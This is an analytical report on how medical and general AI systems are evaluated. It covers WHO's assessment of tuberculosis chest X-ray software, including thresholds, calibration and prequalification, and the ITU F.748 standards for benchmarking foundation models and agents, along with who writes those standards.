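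Common guidance also saves regulators work. HealthAI, a Geneva organization that promotes the regulation of medical AI, notes that a regulator can consider another country's evaluation of a drug or device, and may even accept foreign evidence of conformity as sufficient. For a country with few specialists, relying on a foreign review is probably quicker than building a benchmark from the focus group's documents.

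### The Global Initiative on AI for Health

WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the focus group's successor in July 2023. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* presents it as the long-term institution that the group's members had wanted. The initiative first met in Riyadh in autumn 2023 and again in Singapore in March 2025. The Singapore meeting had 151 participants, 111 of them online (ITU, 2025).

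The initiative has a working group on evaluation, but in Singapore its members were still defining its scope. They agreed that the group was "not positioned to certify or evaluate specific tools". They planned to survey what WHO's member states lack and to write a toolkit that ministries could adapt, with separate assessments of whether a product is ready for the clinic, whether it works and whether it is worth the money. Such a toolkit could help a ministry choose between products, but it would not supply the test data.

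The working group on data came closer to the old plan. Its members ranked their goals by cost, and testing came last:

1. Promote Croissant, a standard way of describing datasets so that computers can find and use them.
2. Build a searchable index of health datasets.
3. Write a protocol for exchanging data and models, with digital signatures and licence terms.
4. Pilot these tools in real health systems, including tests of AI models on data that stay with their owners.

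The group, like the focus group, relied on volunteers and in-kind contributions and had no clear commitment of resources. Putting the tests at the end of the list made them the part most likely to run out of money.

Other groups in Singapore worked on law and intellectual property. The regulatory group promised a draft template law by June 2025, based on an analysis of more than 60 jurisdictions. Some of its members also proposed a treaty requiring countries to recognize each other's approvals of medical AI, and the group accepted this as a long-term aspiration. Six topic groups reported, compared with 24 in the focus group, and several were preparing benchmark datasets or pilot projects for 2025 and 2026.

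In July 2025 the three agencies published a policy brief on AI in traditional medicine. Nutrition Insight's *AI for Good Global Summit* describes a roadmap that includes training for practitioners, global standards for data quality and digital archives to protect traditional knowledge. The brief contains no test. More than three years after its launch, the initiative has apparently not published a score for any AI system.

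### Language models

ITU mentions the late arrival of language models in explaining why the focus group left them out, and this is a fair excuse up to a point. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months before the group closed, and volunteers with dozens of unfinished documents could hardly have started again. But benchmarks built around a specialist's label would have suited chatbots poorly anyway, partly because a chatbot may answer differently when asked the same question again.

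Participants in Singapore raised this problem, along with the speed at which companies replace their models. They also decided to organize evaluation around needs, such as triage or support for clinical decisions, rather than categories such as "chatbot". This makes sense for a ministry, which cares more about whether triage improves than about the technology. Evaluators would still need a way to score free text.

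WHO addressed these systems separately in January 2024, in guidance on large multimodal models, which can process and produce more than one kind of material, such as text and images. The guidance makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, technology companies and health providers, according to HealthITAnalytics' *WHO Releases Governance Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. One, described in UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, is that governments should provide or fund computing power and public datasets, open to developers who agree to follow ethical principles.

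WHO also wants governments to assign an agency to assess and approve these models for health use, and to require independent audits after release, with results for different groups of patients. It says developers should make sure that their models perform well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy, but it does not define "necessary". It supplies no questions, scoring method or pass mark, so an agency would have to design these before carrying out the audits.

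Alami and colleagues also reviewed this guidance and gave it 77% overall, against 57% for the 2021 document, mostly because WHO had used a better method and a broader set of participants. Its implementability score was lower, at 2 out of 7.

Companies have begun to fill the gap. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by 262 doctors. Anyone can use it, but OpenAI sells some of the models tested with it. This is the kind of conflict of interest that WHO's rules for expert panels are meant to prevent.

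### What defenders of the work can claim

ITU's final report calls the deliverables "a solid starting point" for a benchmarking framework but says the work is far from complete. The group's defenders can argue that it should not be judged by its tests alone, because it also produced a shared vocabulary and teaching material and gave poorer countries a way to take part.

Health AI needs a shared vocabulary because a machine-learning engineer may use "validation" for the step in which developers tune a model, while a doctor takes it to mean proof that the model works. The clinical evaluation text therefore defines analytical, clinical and external validation separately. But IMDRF had published its own key terms for machine-learning devices in May 2022, four months before the focus group's glossary, and a company seeking approval has more reason to use the regulators' terms.

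The case for training is stronger. The dental topic group wrote a core curriculum on AI for dental education, an ethics checklist, and a checklist for authors and reviewers of AI research. The *Journal of Dentistry* published a version of the research checklist in 2021. Reviewers can use it without a budget, a platform or a regulator's permission, which makes it one of the focus group's most usable products. Member states also seem to want teaching on AI, since WHO reported in Singapore that they had asked for it to be part of medical training.

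The clinical evaluation group held a workshop on the needs of poorer countries and had contributors from Ghana, Tanzania, Uganda and Bangladesh. An open group under two UN agencies was a sensible place to ask how a tool performs in a rural clinic with an old camera and a poor connection. IMDRF's members come mostly from large or rich economies, whose regulators have less reason to ask this. But taking part cost money, and participants in Singapore worried that the initiative depended on experts who could pay their own way. WHO said it was looking for funds to widen participation. Health ministries in poorer countries have had more direct help from WHO's 2021 recommendation on software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which came out of its ordinary guideline process.

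## WHO's evaluation of software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although drugs can cure most cases. In 2019 about 10 million people fell ill with it, and health services failed to diagnose or report 2.9 million of them, according to WHO (2021). Most people with undiagnosed tuberculosis report no symptoms, so asking about coughs and fevers will not find them. Chest X-rays often reveal the disease, but many of the countries with the most tuberculosis have too few people trained to read the images.

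Several companies sell software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It scores each digital X-ray, for instance from 0 to 100, on how strongly the image suggests the disease. The health service chooses a threshold and sends everyone who scores above it for a laboratory test, usually on sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). The laboratory result then establishes whether they have tuberculosis.

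In March 2021 WHO recommended this class of software, which it calls computer-aided detection, for people aged 15 and over. The health focus group had a tuberculosis topic group, but the evidence came from WHO's own guideline process and from outside organizations that already had X-rays and laboratory results to test the products on.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

In 2014 WHO set minimum targets for an inexpensive first test used to decide who should get a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The test should detect at least 90% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly rule out at least 70% of those without it (specificity). In its 2021 guideline, WHO compared the software with these targets in two uses. In screening, health workers test people who have not sought care, such as prisoners or a patient's neighbours. In triage, they sort patients who have come to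 a clinic.

Suppose a mobile team X-rays 10,000 people in a district where 1% have tuberculosis, so 100 people are ill and 9,900 are not. A program that exactly meets WHO's targets flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It clears 6,930 of the others and wrongly flags 2,970. The laboratory then has to test 3,060 people, or 34 for every case it finds.

Only 3% of the people the software flags have tuberculosis, and it misses ten of the 100 people who have the disease. But the laboratory would have to test all 10,000 people to find all 100, and the software removes the need for more than two-thirds of those tests.

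The same program's flags are correct much more often in a clinic. If 10% of 10,000 patients have tuberculosis, it flags 900 who have the disease and 2,700 who do not, so one flagged patient in four has it. WHO puts the usual share of people with tuberculosis at below 5% among those screened and at 10% to 20% among those triaged.

Because the program produces a score, the health service can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The table shows results for the district of 10,000 people at three thresholds. The middle row uses WHO's target, and the other two use invented but plausible figures.

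| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | People wrongly flagged | Laboratory tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 50% | 95 | 5 | 4,950 | 53 |
| Middle | 90% | 70% | 90 | 10 | 2,970 | 34 |
| High | 80% | 85% | 80 | 20 | 1,485 | 20 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds ten more patients for 1,495 more laboratory tests, or about 150 tests per patient. Lowering it from middle to low finds five more for 1,985 more tests, or nearly 400 per patient. Whether those five are worth it depends on how many tests the laboratory can run and what else the money could buy. The manufacturer can't judge that, so *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review with a WHO co-author, treats the threshold as a decision for the tuberculosis programme.

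### How WHO reached its recommendation

WHO had last issued tuberculosis screening guidelines in 2013, and countries had asked for an update. In 2020 it convened a panel of 20 experts, including officials from Brazil, the Philippines and Belarus, researchers from several universities, and civil society representatives from Indonesia and Kenya. None of the listed members worked for a software company. The United States and Russia paid for the update. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a large funder of health programmes, and the Global Drug Facility, which supplies tuberculosis products to countries, each sent an observer.

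WHO divided the subject into 17 questions, each specifying a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. Question 11 was about the software's accuracy. Teams of outside researchers reviewed the evidence, some for several questions. The team for question 11 came from FIND, a Geneva non-profit that evaluates diagnostic tests; McGill University; the International Organization for Migration; and the Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted alliance against tuberculosis.

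An earlier WHO assessment had already set out the requirements for a fair test. Evaluators needed a standard set of X-rays that developers had never had access to, with each person's diagnosis and medical details. The X-rays had to come from the kind of population in which a health service would use the product. The focus group's ophthalmologists were still looking for a hidden test set like this when their work ended.

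The reviewers found three evaluations that met these conditions. All three covered the same three products, the only ones with a European CE mark by January 2020. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* names them as CAD4TB version 6 from Delft Imaging, Lunit Insight CXR, and qXR version 2 from Qure.ai. The panel saw the results without the brand names.

To make the products comparable, the reviewers set each one to the threshold at which it detected 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. They then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. For methodological reasons, they could not combine the results into one estimate, so the panel worked from ranges.

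| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening | Human | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage | Software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage | Human | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The panel concluded that there was little difference between software and human readers. In screening, the results of both varied widely, and none of the software's results reached WHO's 70% target for specificity. At the lowest specificity, 23%, the program would wrongly flag 7,623 healthy people in the example district, so using it would have little advantage over sending everyone for laboratory testing.

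WHO recommended the software because it did about as well as the people it would replace, even though it often missed the target. I think this was the right comparison for a country with few radiologists, where the alternative may be a general practitioner with no training in reading X-rays, or nobody. The panel similarly noted that the human readers in the studies were probably better than those in many clinics. However, a WHO recommendation does not mean that a product will meet the 90% and 70% targets.

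Panels grade evidence under a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of WHO's recommendation. Here the panel rated the certainty as low and made the recommendation conditional, so programmes "may" use the software in place of human readers. Nine outside experts reviewed the guideline, and WHO's internal committee approved it.

The panel also limited the recommendation to frontal digital X-rays, because nobody had established how the software performs on film. The recommendation does not cover tuberculosis outside the lungs. The panel had no data on whether the products could recognize other lung diseases, which a radiologist might notice on the same image. Everyone the software flags still needs further tests before treatment.

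The panel met online between June and October 2020, and WHO published the guideline on 22 March 2021, according to the USAID IDDS Project's *Ultra Portable X Ray and CAD Curriculum* (2022). The process took about nine months from first meeting to publication, compared with five years for the focus group. WHO could move quickly because other organizations had already collected the X-rays and laboratory results, which is the slow and expensive part of an evaluation.

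Staff of the Stop TB Partnership helped review the evidence, which was awkward because the partnership now supplies the software to countries through its Global Drug Facility. The partnership does not develop these products, and WHO published a summary of how it handled conflicts of interest among panel members and outside reviewers. But few organizations had the data and skills to test the software, and those that did also wanted it used.

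### What other evaluations found

The choice of reference test can change a product's measured accuracy. In *Computer aided detection of tuberculosis on chest radiographs*, Murphy, Habib and colleagues (2020) tested CAD4TB version 6 on X-rays from 5,565 people. All of them had also had an Xpert test, a rapid laboratory test that detects the bacteria's DNA in sputum, and 854 were positive. At 90% sensitivity, the software's specificity was 76%. When the researchers used expert readers' judgement as the reference on a subset of 500 images, specificity rose to 98%. Software that learns from X-rays will naturally agree with people who read X-rays, which is why WHO required a laboratory result. Some of the authors worked for companies connected with the product, so the test was not fully independent, although the data were new to the software.

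Later comparisons covered many more products. In 2021, *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* reported a test in which two clinicians, one expert and one less experienced, read a set of X-rays without knowing the diagnoses. The researchers set each program to the same sensitivity as each clinician and compared specificity, with Xpert results as the reference. Six programs matched the expert, one matched only the less experienced reader, and five matched neither. Most programs did worse on people who had previously had tuberculosis, probably because old scars look like active disease. The performance of some programs also varied with the X-ray equipment.

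Another comparison, *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, tested 12 products on 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The researchers rated each product by the area under the curve, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Two products had values close to 0.9, five were between 0.8 and 0.9, and three were below 0.8.

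A gap that wide matters to a ministry choosing between suppliers, and the 2021 guideline could not have shown it, because WHO reviewed only three products and hid their names from the panel. A third of the people in the South African sample had tuberculosis. Researchers often add cases in this way because a random sample of 774 people would contain only a handful. If the added cases are more advanced than those that screening would find, the software will look better than it is.

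Community screening remains the harder use. Scott et al. (2025) found that the software fell short of the 90% and 70% targets there, although it could still save money by reducing laboratory tests. They also noted that nobody had settled which threshold to use for people found through community screening, who generally have milder disease.

### A new threshold for each place and version

WHO's reviewers found that sensitivity and specificity varied between settings even with the same product and threshold. People with old scars or chronic lung disease get higher scores even when they do not have tuberculosis. Older people and people with HIV may have the disease without its typical signs on an X-ray, and equipment and image quality also affect the score. A threshold that works in a Dhaka clinic may therefore be wrong for a South African mine.

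A threshold chosen for one version of a product may be wrong for the next. A South African comparison found that the threshold needed for a given performance varied between versions of the same software as well as between products. A score of 50 has no fixed meaning, because the developer can change how the program calculates it. If a health service installs an update and keeps its old threshold, it may start missing patients or overloading its laboratory, and it might take months to notice.

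WHO's answer is local calibration. The handbook that accompanies the guideline links to a protocol for collecting data and a web tool for analysing them, and a toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, covers the same task. The procedure is simple in outline:

1. Decide what sensitivity the programme needs and how many laboratory tests it can afford.
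2. X-ray a sample of the people whom the programme will screen, run the software on the images and give the same people laboratory tests.
3. Enter the scores and laboratory results into the web tool, which calculates sensitivity and specificity at each possible threshold.
4. Choose the threshold that meets the target, then keep checking the software against human readers, laboratory results and the share of images it flags.

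The second step is the difficult one because the programme needs enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity. Where 1% of people have it, the programme must X-ray and test 10,000 people to find 100 cases, which still leave a wide margin of error. Calibrating on clinic patients would take far fewer people, but WHO warns that screening tends to find earlier disease, so a threshold set in a clinic may not suit screening. A programme that has to repeat this step for every software update will probably skip it.

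Nguyen and colleagues propose doing short local studies before a programme starts and after any substantial update, and recording which version is in use. This is sensible, but the programme would have to decide which updates are substantial, and the developer knows far more about that.

### How WHO rechecks products

The 2021 recommendation covered any product that performed no worse than the original three in external validation, but WHO had no procedure for deciding which products qualified. Meanwhile, all three original developers released new versions, and many other companies entered the market. The version of CAD4TB that WHO had reviewed dated from 2018. The Malaysian Ministry of Health's *Computer Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X Ray* describes the same problem for buyers, with new products and versions appearing quickly and few published studies in clinics.

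In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent evaluation. FIND ran the products on its validation platform, which holds anonymous X-rays, mostly from low- and middle-income countries, linked to laboratory results and clinical records. A WHO advisory group on tuberculosis diagnostics considered the results in January 2025, and in June WHO announced that six products had met its standard. EATG, a European HIV patients' group, reprinted the announcement as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

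WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), the resulting policy statement, includes FIND's full report as an annex. It treats screening in the community separately from screening in health facilities, which is useful because a product can pass in one setting and fail in the other. BioSpectrum India's *DeepTek AI solution gains WHO recommendation in global fight against TB* (2025) reported that the Indian company DeepTek's product passed in both. The advisory group's members included an employee of FIND, which had run the tests, though WHO can limit such a member's role.

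This arrangement is much better than the one in 2021 because one organization tested competing products on the same images, the developers did not choose the data, and buyers got a list of product names. But four years passed between the two reviews, and the results are for the versions that FIND tested.

According to EATG's reprint, WHO does not yet recommend the software for children under 15, and WHO (2025) kept the wording of the 2021 recommendation in a later guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses. Children's X-rays often show swollen lymph nodes or faint changes instead of the cavities common in adults, so a program trained on adult images may miss the disease. Better X-ray reading would help children most, because laboratory confirmation is difficult in them. In 2021 WHO called the development and evaluation of software for children an urgent need.

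WHO has also drafted a more permanent check. Under prequalification, it assesses individual medical products and publishes a list of those that meet its requirements, which UN agencies and donors use when they buy. WHO (2024) set out in a February 2024 draft what a developer of this software would have to submit:

- Accuracy results on data that the developer did not use for training, from at least two of WHO's world regions, with a laboratory test as one reference and a clinical diagnosis as another.
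- A comparison with at least three trained radiologists.
- Enough people to make the comparison meaningful. WHO recommends more than 15,350 participants for a screening study if 2% have tuberculosis, and more than 3,100 for a triage study if 10% do. Both work out at around 310 people with the disease. A study that selects people by diagnosis needs at least 760 with tuberculosis and more than 1,500 without it.
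- The recommended threshold, and whether it differs between populations or countries.
- A history of software versions. If a developer tested an earlier version, it must explain why the later changes do not undermine the results.

The last requirement covers updates, but it has limited effect because a developer can argue that an update is harmless without testing the software again. WHO's draft also refers developers to a US proposal under which a company describes in advance what it will change and how it will check the result. That seems a workable compromise for software that changes every few months, provided the regulator can see the checks.

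WHO requires manufacturers of the tuberculosis products it recommends to complete prequalification within two years, where that process is available, or lose eligibility for WHO procurement. WHO stated this rule in connection with laboratory tests. If it were applied to X-ray software, some sales would depend on a WHO evaluation. No ITU document on medical AI has had that effect.

In August 2025, WHO (2025) replaced its 2014 targets for screening tests, citing portable X-ray machines and AI among its reasons. According to the trade publication Dark Daily, the new targets cover several kinds of test, including a highly sensitive one used before a second screening test and one with moderate sensitivity but high specificity for places that existing screening does not reach. Separate targets fit the arithmetic above better than a single pair of numbers, because a remote district with little laboratory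 capacity may do best with the high threshold.

### Use in countries and purchasing by donors

The best figures on national use are early. *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening* (Macpherson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of national tuberculosis programmes conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, within a year of the guideline. Sixty of the 123 programmes contacted replied, from countries with 82% of the world's cases. Almost all of those that replied knew of the new screening guidelines.

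Of the 42 countries that used X-rays for screening, 14 used the software, but only four used it for most of their screening. Sixteen were using it in research or planning to try it, and 15 had no plans to introduce it under their current national strategy, with some countries counted in more than one group. Use was more common among the countries with the most tuberculosis, where seven of 15 used it. Eleven of the 55 countries that answered a question about obstacles had never heard of the technology. The others most often named cost, poor infrastructure and unreliable internet connections, and 13 countries said they already had enough radiologists.

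These numbers are low for a WHO recommendation but high for a class of AI products that WHO had endorsed only months before. Use has probably grown since. Donors are a large part of the reason for the uptake, because 79% of the low-income countries in the survey relied mainly on international money for screening.

Stop TB Partnership's *Artificial intelligence-powered computer-aided detection (CAD) software* describes the largest documented effort. The partnership's project supplied portable X-ray machines and software to seven countries, which screened more than 430,000 people between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2023 and found almost 14,000 with tuberculosis, or about one in 31. The software was in real use, on a far larger scale than in any of the focus group's tests. The results do not show how much the software itself contributed, because there was no comparison with human readers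 and the portable machines alone would have reached people whom clinics miss.

Programmes can order several of the products through the Global Drug Facility's catalogue, as they order medicines. The Stop TB Partnership also publishes a practical guide that explains the scores and compares commercial products with WHO's target for a triage test. The donors and the catalogue create demand for evaluation results, which is the last of the five things a usable evaluation standard needs.

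Whether the software is good value depends on the place. Nguyen and colleagues report that the cost of finding a patient varied widely across studies in India, Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia, depending on how many people the programme screened and what it paid for laboratory tests. Some suppliers charge for each image, others for each device. The review found little evidence so far on whether the software leads to more cures or fewer deaths, because most studies measure only accuracy. People flagged by the software benefit only if a laboratory confirms the disease and a clinic treats it.

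## ITU Recommendations for testing foundation models

ITU-T members have been writing standards for testing foundation models since 2023. Study Group 21's experts on AI in multimedia are responsible for the standards, whose numbers begin with F.748. People use a single foundation model to translate letters, write computer programs and look up facts. Unlike the answers of software that only reads chest X-rays, much of this work cannot be checked against a laboratory result.

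| Recommendation | Subject | Registered | Consent | Approved | Registration to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F.748.44 | Benchmarks for foundation models | 19 June 2024 | 24 January 2025 | 16 March 2025 | 9 months |
| F.748.46 | AI agents | 20 June 2024 | 24 January 2025 | 16 March 2025 | 9 months |
| F.748.77 | General framework for assessing foundation models | 22 August 2023 | 17 October 2025 | 14 December 2025 | 28 months |

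An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a flight and booking it. The agent standard took a little longer than the table suggests, since its editor had already filed a first draft at a meeting in Rennes in April 2024, according to ITU's *F.TE-AIA "Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents"* (2024).

A related recommendation, *Requirements and framework for evaluation of multimodal foundation models* (F.748.74, 2026), covers models that handle images and sound as well as text. It went up for consent at the same October 2025 meeting as the general framework but came into force only in June 2026. An uncontested last call takes four weeks, so a member probably objected. The study group consented to criteria for vision models in July 2026. Members have also written or started standards for testing code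 generation, forecasting models and how quickly a service returns answers.

### Inside the benchmark standard

ITU Recommendation F.748.44 lists six qualities to test: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. A tester might check understanding by asking a model what a complaint letter is about, and reasoning by giving it a logic puzzle. Testers usually check robustness by rewording a question or adding spelling mistakes and seeing whether the answer changes.

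The Recommendation also has clauses on test data, methods and tools. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the dataset requirements cover multiple-choice questions, subjective questions (which have no single right answer) and levels of difficulty. These details affect what a score means. A model that knows the answers to 20% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 40%. A buyer who sees that score without the number of options can easily think the model knows twice as much as it does.

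F.748.44 provides for both automated and manual scoring. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers in seconds. Subjective questions need people, and the result depends on who they are, what instructions they have and how they settle disagreements. Manual scoring is also slow. If two people each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 answers, grading one model takes about 167 hours of work. Many developers now use another language model as the grader, which is cheap, but such graders tend to give higher scores to long answers and may also do so for text that resembles their own.

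One metric in the multimodal standard is word error rate, which measures errors in speech transcription. If a speaker says ten words and the model drops one and gets another wrong, the rate is 20%. Another is BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words in a machine's output also appear in a reference text, usually a human translation. Both take little effort to compute and are easy to repeat. But BLEU gives a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference, so it works poorly for open-ended writing.

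ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (F.748.46, 2025) divides its tests into perception and cognition, planning, memory, and execution. An appendix gives formulae for common indicators. Under ITU-T's drafting rules, an appendix only provides information and, unlike an annex, is not part of the standard, so a tester can follow F.748.46 without using the formulae. The examples of benchmark testing in F.748.44 are also in an appendix.

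### Two testers can follow the rules and disagree

F.748.77 sets out the procedure around these tests. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital governance, summarized it in CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*:

1. Analyse what the assessment is for.
2. Prepare the test environment and the datasets.
3. Run the model on the tests.
4. Analyse the results and, if appropriate, publish them.

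The tester assesses the model's functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and suitability for real applications. Testing tools should give consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid favouring particular models or technologies. A company new to testing would benefit from following this guidance, and a buyer could use it to draw up questions for a supplier.

Suppose a city government wants a chatbot for its public helpline and hires two firms to compare models A and B. Both firms follow ITU's framework and find the same scores: A gets 90% on understanding and 60% on reasoning, while B gets 76% and 80%. The first firm weights the two abilities equally, so B wins by 78 to 75. The second thinks understanding matters twice as much on a helpline, so A wins by 80 to 77. In practice the firms would probably also use different questions, so even the individual scores would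 not match.

A standard could prevent this by fixing the questions, the weights and the minimum score. F.748.44's table of contents lists no annex of test questions or clause on pass marks, and ITU describes the Recommendation as a framework for benchmark testing. Of the five things a usable evaluation standard needs, the F.748 texts go furthest on metrics. They help with the first of the five only by classifying tasks and setting rules for data. A tester would have to find the questions, decide what score is good enough and persuade others that the result matters.

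A Recommendation can reasonably leave the questions out, since it is public and cannot keep them secret. If the standard contains only rules, each tester can write fresh questions and keep them hidden, and the rules will outlast any particular set. But F.748.77 also calls for transparent tools and reproducible methods, and an outsider can't reproduce a test without seeing the questions. Most test organizers release a sample and keep the rest secret, or publish each set once they have replaced it. A standard could specify one of these arrangements and who keeps the secret questions.

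### Product quality and dangerous capabilities

Governments that worry about the most advanced models want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a power company's computers or evade human control. A model can be accurate, reliable and pleasant to use and still be able to do these things, and improvements in its knowledge and reasoning tend to make it better at them.

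F.748.44 appears to deal only with product quality. In its 2024 summary of the draft, ITU argued that evaluation was becoming critical "at the society level" because of models' potential risks. ITU dropped this argument from its summary of the approved text, which describes a standard that helps companies improve their models and users choose products.

F.748.77 includes security. CADE's summary mentions resistance to adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail) and safe operation in practical use. These tests measure how well a product withstands attack, but not what a model could do for an attacker if it complied with their requests.

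The January 2025 meeting put the benchmark and the agent standard on the fast approval route, which is not for texts with policy implications. It put two other texts on generative AI, a general framework for AI-generated content and one on assessment methods for multimedia applications, through the slower traditional process (ITU, 2025). A test for dangerous capabilities would have policy implications, so it would belong on the slower route. Some of its content would also be unsuitable for a free public document.

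Other ITU-T groups work on security and on what happens after release. Study Group 17, the security group, covers protection of personal data and defences against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound). According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), it is also analysing the risks at each step an agent takes, from perceiving its surroundings to acting, and plans to propose protections for the agent's whole life cycle. This work is meant to keep agents safe from attackers, and it could in time give testers a list of attacks to try.

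Recommendation Q.4081, approved in January 2026, is for telephone companies that use AI to manage traffic and find faults. CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* describes methods for checking the incoming data, the accuracy of predictions and the use of computing power. Operators also look for drift, a change in conditions that makes a model less accurate. For example, if a stadium opens next to a phone mast, a model trained on last year's traffic will start to predict badly on match days. The Recommendation is not mandatory, but it is one of ITU's more practical AI standards because operators already have the data and have a reason to check them, since they suffer when the model fails.

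### What happened to models while ITU worked

ITU registered the general framework in August 2023 and approved it at the end of 2025. In that time, GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts found hard, was published and nearly stopped being useful as a benchmark. When it came out in November 2023, specialists in the relevant fields scored 65%. OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model available to the public when ITU registered the framework, scored 39%. By the end of 2025, the best models scored around 90% on the most carefully checked part of the set.

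The models had also changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a similar model that anyone could download. Study Group 21 was then in the second week of its meeting, and it consented to the benchmark standard four days later. Such models' scores depend partly on how much computing the tester allows for each question, so a test report has to give that amount.

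The ITU published F.748.77 on 11 March 2026, nearly three months after its approval. The process took more than two and a half years from registration to publication. The joint video team took about two years to develop the H.264 video standard, but devices still decode H.264 more than two decades later, and a document on testing AI will not stay useful for that long.

Broad headings such as "reasoning" and "reliability" age slowly, so delay has done little harm to the general framework, but it has done more to the more specific texts. By 2025 developers were selling agents that could write and test software on their own, but ITU's benchmark for agents was still a draft in 2026. ITU's *RGM Output* (2026) records that experts worked on the draft at an online meeting in January, and it was not among the texts that got consent in July. In June the Chinese government research institute CAICT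 and a partner in Nanjing proposed another standard, for testing how well agents remember things.

The people involved know that standards lag behind the technology. *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report on AI standards from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, lists this gap as the first of four difficulties. An expert from CAICT led the report, and two ITU staff members contributed to it.

### Who writes the standards

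Every organization named in the public records as proposing or supporting these standards is Chinese. ITU (2025) lists four bodies behind the proposal to consent to F.748.77: CAICT, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; China Mobile, a state-owned phone company; the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. They submitted the proposal on 23 September 2025, less than four weeks before the meeting agreed to it.

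In ITU's *F.TE-AIA* (2024), China Telecom, the ministry itself and a Nanjing research institute make the equivalent proposal for agents. The record for the benchmark standard lists four editors and no supporting organizations. Two of the editors, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, appear to be the same people the World Internet Conference's report lists under CAICT and China Telecom.

China Mobile and China Telecom develop foundation models, so they have an interest in how such models are tested. Interests like this are normal at ITU-T, which relies on other members to object, but the public records list no rival developer as having worked on these texts.

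Other countries do attend. The July 2026 meeting had 509 participants from 35 countries (ITU, 2026). A Huawei executive chairs Study Group 21, but in January 2025 its eleven vice-chairs came from eleven other countries, including the United States, Sweden, Japan, India, Kenya and Brazil. The British vice-chair works for the department that runs Britain's AI Security Institute. A Nokia manager based in the United States and a China Telecom manager jointly lead the working party that includes the AI experts. That working party also handles video coding, which is probably why many of the Western engineers attend. The telecoms companies that send them have a lot of money at stake in the next video format, and much less in standards for testing chatbots.

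Counts by country for ITU-T's AI work alone are hard to find, but figures for the whole sector show how much its leadership has changed. SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, compared leadership posts in 2001–2004 and 2017–2020. In the earlier period, American organizations held 22 posts as chairs and vice-chairs and 60 as rapporteurs, who lead the drafting, while China had one vice-chair and three rapporteurs. In 2017–2020, China evidently had the largest share of rapporteurs, ahead of South Korea (13%), Japan (8%), the United States (5%) and Germany (4%).

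Chinese organizations have good reasons to draft ITU Recommendations. In June 2024, four Chinese government bodies set a target for the country to help write more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. According to the World Internet Conference, China has also revised its rules so that it can adopt ITU standards as national ones, as it can with ISO and IEC standards. A Chinese institute that gets a text approved by ITU-T therefore helps meet the target and may also influence its home market.

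American and European developers have few comparable incentives. The US government prefers standards that companies write voluntarily and from the bottom up, and its standards institute is shaping its proposals on AI testing to fit those of ISO and IEC. In Europe, the AI Act gives legal weight to standards from the European standards bodies, whose AI committee had published 15 standards by June 2025, 12 of them ISO or IEC texts. A company that wants to influence the rules it must follow in Europe will send its experts to these bodies. Developers also share test questions and scoring software through open projects such as MLCommons and Hugging Face, which don't need ITU approval.

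CIRA's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), an American study of China's role in standards, recommended incentives for American participation, which suggests a belief that the market would not produce enough of it. The World Internet Conference is more optimistic, reporting that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, like Alibaba and Huawei, regularly send experts to ITU, ISO, IEC and other bodies. But it does not say which companies send experts to which bodies, and none of the three American companies appears in the public records of the F.748 tests.

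Study Group 21's drafts might not exist without their Chinese authors, and Chinese authorship doesn't make a test method worse. But adoption is a problem because a developer in California or Paris who had no part in writing a draft has no particular reason to trust it or publish scores based on it.

### The search for users

F.748.44 is in force and free to download. One search of academic preprints and two of the Chinese-language web for its number found no law, certification scheme or paper that uses it. The searches did not cover purchasing rules or the reports that developers publish with new models, and a Chinese provincial tender, for instance, might cite the standard without leaving much trace online. The result is therefore weak evidence that the standard is unused, though there is no evidence of use.

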